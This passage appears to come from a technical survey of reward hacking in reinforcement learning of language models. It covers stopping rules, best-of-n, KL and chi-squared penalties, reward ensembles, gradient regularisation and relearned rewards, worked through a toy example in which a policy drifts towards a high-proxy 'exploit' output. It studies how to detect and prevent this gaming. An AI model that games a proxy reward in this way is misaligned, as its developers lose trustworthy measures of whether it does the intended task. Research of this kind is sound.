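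A stopping rule that uses only the proxy must therefore treat both cases alike. Stopping on the plateau loses 0.2 of true reward when the third output is excellent, while continuing to the end loses about 2 when it is an exploit. Continuing is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the third output is excellent exceeds about 91%, and estimating that probability requires evidence about the true reward.

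### How often the true objective falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where optimising a proxy eventually lowered the true reward. They used small simulated environments: grids, a path beside a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. They varied how strongly they optimised each proxy by computing policies that ranged from nearly uniformly random to nearly optimal for that proxy. Among 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

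This count includes falls of any size. The policies came from value iteration, which uses the known rules of the environment, and the rewards were random. The 19.3% is therefore evidence that falls are common across many kinds of task, but not an estimate of how often they occur in language-model training.

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent a policy by its visit counts (its occupancy measure). The possible counts form a convex shape with flat faces, and both objectives are linear on it. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two rewards is measured after removing any part of either reward that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

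From a point inside the shape, steepest ascent moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true objective if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's is below 90°. When some action's probability reaches zero, the path meets a face and has to turn and continue along it. The new direction may lower the true objective. In the three-output example, the true objective falls along the edge between the correct answer and the exploit, after the weak answer's probability has reached zero.

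### Stopping at a safe angle

The same geometry gives a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit θ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward could then be as much as φ + θ. If φ + θ is less than 90°, the step raises every true reward that the limit allows, but if it is more, the step lowers at least one of them.

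Developers can calculate φ from the proxy gain per unit of distance travelled in visit counts, which equals the length of the proxy's direction vector times cos φ. The condition φ + θ < 90° is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step for which

(gain in J_P) / (distance in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

If the gain per unit distance keeps falling along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true objective of any point on the path. The worst case is over all true rewards of a given size within the angle θ. If the gain per unit distance does not fall steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true objective still does not fall before then. If the real angle exceeds θ, the guarantee fails, and the loss can be as large as without the rule.

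Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in their simulated environments, and it prevented every fall in true reward. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, since it stops training as soon as any allowed true reward would fall. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment, and tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

In the three-output example, the stopping rule can either prevent training or let it run to the end, depending on the exploit's proxy reward. For a single prompt, the visit counts are the output probabilities, and removing the irrelevant part of a reward means subtracting its average over the outputs. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is then about 101°. A developer who knew this could not guarantee that even the first step was safe and so would not train, although training can raise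 the true objective from 0.38 to 0.998. The angle gives the exploit as much weight as the other outputs, even though the policy rarely produces it. Correcting the exploit's proxy reward to −1 shrinks the angle to about 4°, and the rule then lets training continue until the policy reaches the correct answer.

Applying the rule to a language model would require estimating distances between distributions over an enormous number of outputs. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expensive expert judgements. But a valid limit has to cover errors on outputs that no expert has seen, and uniform accuracy is hard to establish for the same reason.

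### At most one turning point

The best stopping point would be easier to find if the true objective could change direction only once, because the first clear decline would then show that the peak had passed. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study whether it can change direction more than once under methods that select among outputs without training. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n optimises the proxy harder.

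They state that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They require that a larger n shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, and that the derivative of the log-probability with respect to n increases with the proxy score. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions.

The theorem is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the half of outputs with the lowest proxy scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from the 90th to the 99th, and 1 for the top 1%. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

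1 − 0.5^n + 0.9^n − 0.99^n.

It changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falling to 0.29 at n = 25, and then rising to 0.95 at n = 300. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function over shifting distributions, but the function in the proof also changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if the true reward, plotted against the proxy's percentile u, turns at most once. Write r(u) for the true reward at percentile u, and assume that it is smooth. The expected true reward changes with n at the rate

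∫ r′(u) |ln u| uⁿ du.

Suppose r rises until u₀ and then falls. Dividing the integral by u₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign. As n grows, (u/u₀)ⁿ shrinks where r′ is positive and grows where r′ is negative. The integral can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. The same argument works, with the signs reversed, if r falls and then rises.

If the true reward changes direction at most once during training, it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Khalaf and colleagues relate the shape to whether the true reward increases or decreases with the proxy at each end of the proxy's range. An imperfect proxy does not necessarily produce a Goodhart curve, as Wahi (2026) also points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. For example, a proxy that is off by a constant still ranks every output correctly.

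In the three-output example, the true reward changes direction once as the proxy score rises, going from 0 to 1 to −1. Best-of-n has an expected true reward of 2 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ − 1, which peaks at 0.84 for n = 6 and reaches zero at about n = 69. With the same starting distribution and proxy, the averaged policy-gradient path peaks at 0.998. Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it is among the n outputs, while policy gradient at first makes the exploit rarer. The height of the peak therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as the proxy, and a result about best-of-n does not guarantee that the true reward changes direction only once during a training run.

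Choosing n for best-of-n also requires some true reward scores. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. In one test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. Tuning a softer version of the selection raised the expected true reward by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n, for n of about 50 or more.

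### Errors that slow or speed up training

Training runs are finite, so reward errors also matter because they can change how fast the true objective rises. Shang and colleagues classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to this effect. They study training on one prompt, with exact gradients, very small steps, and logits that are linear in fixed features.

An error in the proxy's score for an output usually does little harm if that score is below the initial value of J_P. J_P never falls along the exact path, so such an output always has a negative advantage, which pushes its own logit down. The logit could rise only through features shared with other outputs. In the three-output example, J_P starts at 0.322, so it would matter little whether the proxy gave a bad output 0 or 0.3. The exception is an error that gives the best output a score this low.

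Errors on very rare outputs are benign too, but only for a limited time. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree except on a set of outputs whose initial probability is q, where they differ by at most Δ. With separate logits, Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T, within a total variation distance of ε, if

q ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10T)).

Because of the exponential, this guarantee covers only a very short time. With Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, an output with an initial probability of one in a million is guaranteed to be harmless only up to T = 1.15, or about 11 updates with a step size of 0.1. Actual runs can stay safe for far longer. In the restarted example, lowering the exploit's initial probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the time to even odds from 270 to about 2,530. But a time limit is still necessary, because an exploit with the highest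 proxy reward eventually takes over.

Beneficial errors in the proxy reward underrate mediocre outputs. If a mediocre output is much more common than the best one, its logit rises faster despite its smaller advantage, and the policy concentrates on it. The gradient then almost vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that with separate logits and the correct reward, the policy takes time at least of order π₀^(−14/13) to get close to the best output, where π₀ is that output's initial probability. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, the time is at most of order 1/π₀, so the gap grows without limit as π₀ shrinks.

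The effect can be large in the three-output example if the third output is the excellent answer and the second is the mediocre one. With the exact rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the excellent answer reaches a probability of 50% after about 7,200 units of time. If the proxy scores the mediocre answer 0 instead, this takes about 70. With an initial probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the two times are roughly 780,000 and 670. The drawback is that if a run never finds the excellent answer, the proxy does less to favor mediocre answers over bad ones.

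The same stalling makes another kind of error harmful. If a bad output has a moderately high proxy reward and is more likely than the best output, the policy can spend a long time near it, even though the best output has a higher proxy reward. If the features of the two outputs have a negative inner product, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If the inner product is positive, progress towards one output can help the policy progress towards the other.

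This affects whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints on each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only when the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. In other such cases, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the stricter reward failed.

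They also tested whether the classification helps in choosing a reward model. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The standard measure of a reward model is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Their modified measure ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the language model's average proxy reward. It usually predicted the increase in true reward better than the standard measure, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Even the modified measure would therefore be a weak basis for deciding how long to train on a given proxy.

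### Rewards that barely distinguish outputs

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. With a separate logit for each output, the squared length of the gradient is at most the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, because the squared length weights each squared advantage by π(y)² and the variance weights it by π(y). If the likely outputs have nearly equal scores, the gradient is small, however accurately the proxy ranks them.

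Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a small gradient does not grow quickly when the reward variance is low, because the higher derivatives are small too. For a general language model trained with very small steps, the time needed to raise any expected reward, true or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. Making V a thousand times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

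They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model for six epochs with several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. A larger reward model again stood in for the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the initial policy's output pairs correctly. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's outputs. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow.

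In the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The best reward model therefore depends on when the run stops. In a second experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

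Low variance can also delay harm. In the restarted three-output example, the exploit scores only 0.2 more than the correct answer, and the initial proxy variance is about 0.0004. This is why the takeover needs 270 units of time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes much of this delay. With only two distinct rewards, it makes the size of the difference between them irrelevant. For very large groups, the equation becomes

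dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2),

and the exploit reaches even odds after about 10 units. For groups of eight, it takes about 21. A proxy that only slightly prefers an exploit can therefore corrupt a GRPO run much sooner than a run with plain policy gradient.

### Stopping by a trusted measure

If developers can't bound the reward error, they need direct evidence of the true reward. Human experts or thorough tests may be too slow or expensive to use on every training sample, but may still be practical for scoring a few hundred outputs at each checkpoint. Developers can then keep the checkpoint with the best score and stop training once later ones are clearly worse.

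*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule of this kind for a shared computing cluster. The rule ends a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main simulation, the score peaked and then declined in 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, and the rest stayed healthy. The rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that ended runs at a fixed fraction of the planned training wrongly stopped about 65% of the healthy runs, and one based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38% of the declining runs.

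No language model was trained for this comparison, and the simulator gives every declining run the single-peaked shape that the rule is designed to detect. Even in this favourable setting, the results depended on how often runs were evaluated and how many consecutive falls were required before stopping. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came after every 5% of planned training, but less than 1% when they came after every 30%. When it required four consecutive falls instead of two, it almost never stopped a run.

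The right interval between evaluations depends on how quickly an exploit can spread. When an exploit's probability is 1%, a test of 300 outputs has about a 95% chance of including it. In the restarted example with a step size of 0.1, plain policy gradient takes about 2,400 more updates to bring the exploit to 10%, which leaves time for several more tests. GRPO with groups of eight takes only about 190, so if developers evaluate every 500 updates, the exploit could go from rare to dominant between two tests.

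Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the trusted measure also optimises for that measure to some extent. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90%, and developers test each on a separate set of 300 problems. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 3 points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new problems removes this bias, but it does not correct systematic faults in the measure. Wahi notes that in practice even the "true" reward is an approximation from independent tests, expert reviews or similar evidence.

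An alternative that takes fewer resources is to stop training when a detector finds signs that the model is exploiting the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reward model, and reports that stopping on the detector's signal gave substantially better results than training without it, and better results than a KL penalty. The paper measures results by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so any bias in GPT-4's judgements carries over to the comparison.

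Stopping early does not change the proxy reward. In the three-output example, a developer who stops at the peak has a policy that gives the correct answer 99.9% of the time, but the exploit still has the highest proxy reward. If someone later resumes training on the same proxy, the policy continues towards the exploit.

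## What a KL penalty or a robust objective adds

Instead of stopping a run early, developers can change the objective, and with it the policy to which training converges. The most common change is a KL penalty, here with coefficient β and reference policy π_ref:

J_β(π) = J_P(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, define the policy

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_P(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r_P(y)/β).

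Taking logarithms gives r_P(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalised objective leaves

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal. The unique optimum is therefore π_β.

With separate logits, gradient ascent converges to this policy, π_β, even if the total step length is unbounded. Let w_y be the logit of y minus its optimal value, log π_ref(y) + r_P(y)/β. The gradient component for y is −βπ(y)(w_y − w̄), where w̄ is the average of w under the current policy. The largest w falls and the smallest rises, so the gap between them never grows. This keeps every probability above some positive number, so the gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least β times the smallest probability.

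Without the penalty, the sampling noise vanishes because the policy becomes deterministic. The policy π_β is not deterministic, but at π_β all outputs have the same penalised reward, β log Z, so a leave-one-out baseline cancels the noise. Without a baseline, the noise persists, and a run with a constant step size fluctuates around π_β. Step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions would average this noise out.

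These results concern the penalised proxy objective. How good π_β is by the true reward depends on β and on the reward errors.

### Choosing β in the three-output example

With the initial policy as the reference, the formula gives the following optima.

| β | Weak answer | Correct answer | Exploit | KL | J_P | J_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
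| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000001 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 0.92 | −0.17 |

The true objective peaks at just under 0.85, when β ≈ 0.21. With a larger β, the policy puts too much probability on the weak answer, and with a smaller β, it puts too much on the exploit.

We cannot determine this value from the proxy alone, for the same reason that we cannot use the proxy alone to decide when to stop a run. In the variant where the third output is an excellent answer and the proxy is exactly right, J_T equals J_P, so β = 0.05 gives the best result in the table instead of the worst.

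Making the exploit rarer in the reference policy helps only a little. The exploit is (0.01/0.39) exp(0.2/β) times as likely as the correct answer, so it becomes the more likely of the two when β falls below 0.055. If its reference probability were one in a million instead of 0.01, the threshold would still be 0.016.

The penalty can also bring the exploit back sooner. In an integration of the exact gradient flow with β = 0.2, the true objective rises to about 0.95 at a total step length of about 150, then falls to 0.85 by about 800 and settles there. Without a penalty, the true objective is still above 0.99 at that point. Early in both runs the exploit's probability falls below its reference value of 1%, and the penalty pushes it back up. In a very long run the penalised policy does better, because it stops at an exploit probability of 6% while the unpenalised policy converges to the exploit.

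### Overoptimisation curves

Much of the later work on this trade-off builds on measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n selection.

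Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in true reward followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the fitted constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, since it has an infinite slope at d = 0.

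In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it increased the proxy reward but did not measurably increase the true reward. This finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, according to the paper.

The three-output example shows how this can happen. Near its peak, the unpenalised run has a KL divergence of about 0.94, a proxy objective of 0.80 and a true objective of 0.998. The penalised optimum π_β with the same divergence, at β ≈ 0.145, has a slightly higher proxy objective of 0.81 but a true objective of only 0.81. π_β maximises the proxy objective among policies at that divergence, but many of those policies have a higher true objective.

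Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the true reward. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence.

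Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact proxy gain at the penalised optimum. Because r_P is β log(π_β/π_ref) plus a constant, the gain over the reference policy is

β [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β)].

They present this as disproving the earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But the square root is correct in the important case where proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy. If their standard deviation is σ, the gain is σ²/β and the divergence K is σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ√(2K).

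In their experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The comparison uses the reward the methods optimised, so it measures how efficiently they raise the proxy reward. An algorithm that reached the limit would not necessarily do better on the true reward.

How far one can safely optimise a proxy also depends on how much preference data it was built from. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a standard entropy inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, and minimising over t gives σ√(2K). A similar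 argument limits the gain from M comparisons to roughly σ√(2 log M), because responses that appear in no comparison look no better than average.

It follows that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true rewards and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root in √log M. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates π_β, but did not train a policy. Their theory concerns the true reward but covers only errors due to limited or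 noisy comparisons, not a bias shared by all the annotators.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The formula for π_β requires Z to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. If this makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too, Z is infinite for every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

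The construction takes outputs with a proxy reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the probability that the reference policy gives to such outputs.

With c = 10 and a heavy tail of q = t^(−3), the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. With a light tail of q = e^(−t), it stays near 10 at both thresholds. A heavy tail therefore lets the policy gain any amount of proxy reward while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

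If the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value approaches its value under the reference policy as the divergence tends to zero. The KL penalty then permits policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and no gain in true reward. This result holds even if the error depends on the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly and that training dynamics determine which ones training finds. A bounded proxy reward prevents this failure, but not ordinary exploits like the one in the three-output example.

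By contrast, they prove that with light tails, if the error and the true reward are independent and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward of π_β grows without bound as β tends to zero. The factor exp(r_P/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and because the two are independent, the error factor does not affect the distribution of the true reward. The penalised optimum therefore has the same expected true reward as it would if the proxy were exact. This argument requires Z to be finite at every β, as it is for normal distributions. If the error has a tail of e^(−t), Z is already infinite at β = 1.

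Errors that average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all outputs with very high proxy rewards then have true rewards in that range. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of outputs above a proxy threshold tends to zero as the threshold rises. The limit is still finite, but it is 1, because outputs with true rewards near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.

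They also examined the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text from a chat model looked approximately normal, while the larger model's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

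Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are dependent, so that outputs with large positive errors tend to be bad ones. The exploit in the three-output example is one such output.

### Reward error and ensembles

Optimising the proxy instead of the true reward at the same β multiplies each output's probability in the penalised optimum by exp(δ(y)/β) before normalisation, where δ(y) is the reward error. The exploit has an error of 2, so this factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this relation to derive an exact expression for the loss of true reward. For bounded rewards, they also show that the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, where the constant depends on β.

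The second result offers a reason why developers average the scores of several reward models. If the models are drawn independently and their expected score for every output equals the true reward, the loss due to reward error shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of models. This guarantee concerns the true reward, but it also assumes exact optimisation of the penalised objective.

Suppose each reward model independently gives the exploit a score of 1 or −3 with equal probability, so its expected score is the correct −1. A single model overrates the exploit half the time. With sixteen models, the average exceeds the correct answer's score of 0.8 only if all sixteen overrate the exploit, which happens in about one in 65,000 ensembles. But if the models share training data in which annotators preferred the exploit, they may all give it a score near 1, and averaging won't remove the error.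 Correcting it requires new information about the exploit, for example from retraining the reward models on the policy's current outputs.

Disagreement between models can also indicate that the reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards where models or annotators disagree, and proves convergence to a fixed point of the discounted problem. To relate this result to the true reward, the paper assumes that uncertainty bounds the reward error, which fails when all the models make the same mistake.

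### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

A different approach assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose proxies because they work for the behaviour they have in mind. They propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ² = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

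The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than the KL divergence. Raising the exploit's probability from 1% to 50% contributes about 25 to the chi-squared sum but only about 2 to the KL divergence.

The correlation leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them p (proxy) and q (true). If their correlation is c, then

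q = c·p + √(1 − c²)·u,

where u also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with p. Under a new policy π, one can measure the average of p but not that of u. The average of u under π equals the average of (π/π_ref − 1)u under the reference policy. Since u is uncorrelated with p, only the part of π/π_ref − 1 that is also uncorrelated with p matters, and its variance is χ² − (E_π p)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

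E_π q ≥ c·E_π p − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − (E_π p)²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives this bound and trains the policy to maximise its right-hand side. This amounts to a max-min problem, maximising the policy's reward under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues' objective, in the same units, is E_π p − √(1 − c²)·√χ². Dividing it by c also gives a lower bound on E_π q, but a looser one. Both bounds hold for the true reward if the assumed correlation is right and the policy produces only outputs that the reference policy can produce.

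In the three-output example, the correlation is 0.90. The max-min optimum drops the weak answer and gives the exploit a probability of 3.1%, reaching a true objective of 0.94. The optimum of Laidlaw and colleagues' objective gives the exploit a probability of 3.9% and reaches 0.92. Both do better than the best KL-penalised optimum, which reaches 0.85 even though its β was chosen using the true reward.

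The weakness is that developers have to know the correlation. If they set it to 0.999, the max-min optimum is to always give the exploit. A sample of 100 outputs from the initial policy has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. In such a sample the proxy is 0.8 times the true reward, so the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations, and on a language model. In tasks with several steps, their penalty compares the two policies' visit counts, not just their choices in each state. This version of the penalty gave better true rewards in all four settings.

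Liu and colleagues used the same settings and a small grid world, and reported higher worst-case rewards than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In the language-model test, averaging several reward models raised the true reward only slightly above that of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to determine the correlation, so they trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. Some trained policies reached situations that the reference policy never visited. They left those runs out of the worst-case scores, and the lower bound does not cover them either.

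Their convergence theorem is a stationarity result for the max-min objective. Its error bound has terms proportional to 1/T, 1/N and n^(−1/4), where T is the number of updates, N is the batch size and n is the number of samples used to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference. Halving the last term takes sixteen times as many samples. The theorem alone establishes nothing about the true reward, but the lower bound does. The lower bound is zero for the reference policy, so if the assumptions hold, any policy for which it is positive has a higher true objective than the reference.

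### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reference policy. They maximise

J_P(θ) − γ‖∇J_P(θ)‖²,

which steers training away from steep regions of the proxy objective. The gradient of the extra term requires second derivatives, which they approximate by computing the policy gradient at two nearby parameter settings.

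They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy that gives two similar answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that frequent sharp differences put a lower bound on the error in the proxy's predicted preferences. To link flat regions in parameter space to fewer such differences, they also assume a smooth proxy and a policy that chooses continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the distance between answers is hard to define.

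The theorem gives no lower bound on the true reward. It shows that sharp regions contain errors, but flat regions may contain them too, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-output example, a policy that always gives the exploit is in such a region. It has a zero gradient and the highest proxy objective, so it maximises the regularised objective for every γ. Once the policy no longer gives the weak answer, the regularised objective rises all the way from the correct answer to the exploit unless γ exceeds about 13.

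The experiments are more encouraging than this example. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the gradient norm rose just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. It also did better than a KL penalty in their other tests, including one where GPT judged the outputs and one where a rule-based reward led models to focus too much on answer format.

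## What changes when the reward is relearned during training

Developers can refit the reward model during training on new ratings of the current policy's outputs. This changes the proxy reward itself, which penalties and robust objectives leave as it is. If an exploit has become common, the new data will contain examples of it, and the refitted model may score them correctly.

When the reward is relearned during training, the convergence theorem for a single recursion no longer applies, because its proof relies on J_P rising on average from one late update to the next. Refitting the reward can change J_P even if the policy stays the same. In the three-output example, if the policy always outputs the exploit and a refit corrects the exploit's score from 1 to −1, J_P drops from 1 to −1.

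Refitting the reward model in small, frequent steps does not restore the convergence theorem. Let r_φ be the reward model with parameters φ. The policy update follows E[r_φ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)], which treats φ as fixed. If φ depends on θ, this is not the gradient of the expected score, because it omits the policy's effect on the reward model. There is a good reason to omit that effect, since the full gradient would also favour outputs that make the next reward model give higher scores. But the average update may then not be the gradient of any function, and such updates can cycle indefinitely without converging.

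### Two time scales

The usual theory treats the reward model and the policy as two coupled recursions:

φ_{n+1} = φ_n + a_n [h(φ_n, θ_n) + noise],

θ_{n+1} = θ_n + b_n [g(φ_n, θ_n) + noise].

Here h moves the reward model towards the ratings of the current policy's outputs, and g is the policy gradient under the current reward model. The theory goes back to Borkar's *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997). Both step-size sequences must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the ratio b_n/a_n must tend to zero. Steps of n^(−0.6) for the reward model and 1/n for the policy meet these conditions. After a million updates, the total step length is about 626 for the reward model and 14.4 for the policy.

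The policy therefore changes little while the reward model approaches φ*(θ), the fit for that policy. The policy then follows dθ/dt = g(φ*(θ), θ), as if the reward model were always at φ*(θ).

Borkar's later paper, *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales: The General Case* (2024), lists the other assumptions. They include the usual conditions on smoothness, noise and bounded iterates. The reward model must also have a single stable equilibrium φ*(θ) for each policy, φ* must be Lipschitz in θ, and the policy equation must have a single globally stable equilibrium θ*. Under these assumptions, the run converges to (φ*(θ*), θ*) with probability one.

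At this limit, refitting the reward model on the policy's outputs would not change the reward model, and the policy gradient under that reward model is zero. The true reward affects the limit only to the extent that the ratings reflect it.

A small example shows why the speeds matter. Let θ measure how much a policy overuses some phrase, and let φ be the penalty that the reward model has learned for it. Suppose that on average

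dφ/dt = 3θ − φ and dθ/dt = ρ(2θ − φ),

where ρ is the speed of the policy relative to the reward model. Once the penalty has settled at 3θ, the second equation becomes dθ/dt = −ρθ, and the habit dies out. But the penalty takes time to settle, and meanwhile the habit grows. The pair converges to zero only if ρ is below 1/2. At equal speeds it spirals outwards. A ratio that tends to zero eventually falls below any such threshold, whereas with constant step sizes one has to choose a small enough ratio. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) treats these as two separate limits: shrinking the fast step size reduces the random fluctuations, and shrinking the ratio separates the two speeds.

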